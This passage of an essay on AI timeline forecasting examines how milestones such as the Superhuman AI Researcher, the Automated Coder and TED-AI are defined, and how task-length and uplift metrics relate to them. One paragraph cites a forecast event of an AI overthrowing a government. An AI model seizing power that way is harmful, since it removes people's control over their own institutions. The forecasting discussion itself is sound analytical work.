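Some disagreement remains even when the event and its definition stay the same. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a SAR will exist, and the resulting dates differ by more than a year. Extrapolating how much faster employees say AI makes them gives mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate.

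### What the narrower targets leave open

The definition of a SAR is clever because it replaces "as good as a human researcher" with a choice a company could make. But no company will ever face that choice, because its managers will want both people and AI, so nobody will see which they would give up. The answer may also depend on how long the arrangement would last. A company might prefer the AI for a month, to finish experiments already under way, but prefer the people for ten years, because they would be better at choosing what to study next. Schulman thinks deciding what people want from AI will be the last part of the work left to humans, and the definition doesn't specify who would do it once the researchers had gone.

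A SAR could also exist while human researchers are still very useful. Suppose AI alone produces 120 units of research a year, the best human team without AI produces 100, and the two together produce 200. The company passes the test but keeps all its researchers. An outsider who expected "automated AI research" to replace them would think nothing had happened.

The same problem affects an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

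The definition of TED-AI includes the word "virtually", and Toner quotes Cotra's complaint that people can interpret phrases such as "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in massively different ways. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a slightly different standard. An AI as good as an average accountant could automate most accounting without outdoing the best accountants. An AI could also outdo the best experts at 99% of tasks and still be unable to do some office jobs that depend on the remaining 1%.

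Even a seemingly more objective target, the length of the tasks AI can complete, depends on the reliability required and the kind of task. METR measures this length in hours of human work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the length at which AI succeeds half the time is about 20 times greater for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than for METR's tasks. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it seems to be a third to a half of the length for METR's tasks.

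Suppose AI succeeds half the time at METR tasks that take a person 16 hours. By these ratios, it would also succeed half the time at easily checked tasks that take 320 hours, or eight working weeks, but only at company tasks that take five to eight hours. "AI can complete month-long software projects" would be true for easily checked tasks and far from true for the others. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a 20-fold increase takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months. Redwood Research thinks the true factor could be well over 100, which would take more than two years.

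Task length is also hard to relate to the event that forecasters want to predict. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what task length would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from it, so that no speedup counts as zero, and extrapolate the time this number takes to double.

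For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the number is 0.5. If that number doubles every six months, engineers are five times as fast after 18 months and 17 times as fast after 30. A forecaster has to decide which of these speeds would make a company prefer AI to its engineers, and in this example choosing the higher one makes the date a year later. Uplift is also easy to confuse with the speed of AI progress as a whole. Lifland and colleagues stress that progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than employees who are 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on things such as computing power.

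Christiano's event depends on the government as well as on the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. A model that could overthrow a government with poor computer security might fail against a better prepared one, so better defenses could delay the event without any change in AI. The event is therefore an awkward measure of AI progress, but a good one to forecast for a government deciding how much to spend on defense.

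Toner also suggests naming vivid physical events, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Almost nobody could dispute whether that had happened, but it would come long after the decisions that forecasts are supposed to inform. A SAR might come early enough to inform those decisions, but outsiders might hardly be able to detect it.

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's odds are also for the current course. Readers can easily miss this condition. All of these forecasters want AI companies to slow down or pause. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 55% chance if nobody slows down, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is 0.7 × 55%, or about 39%, so the forecaster thinks a SAR in 2027 is likely if nobody slows down but unlikely overall. If 2027 ends without a SAR after one company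 has paused for three months, people will argue about whether the pause was "substantial". Forecasters could settle most of that argument in advance by publishing both probabilities and saying how long a pause has to last to count.
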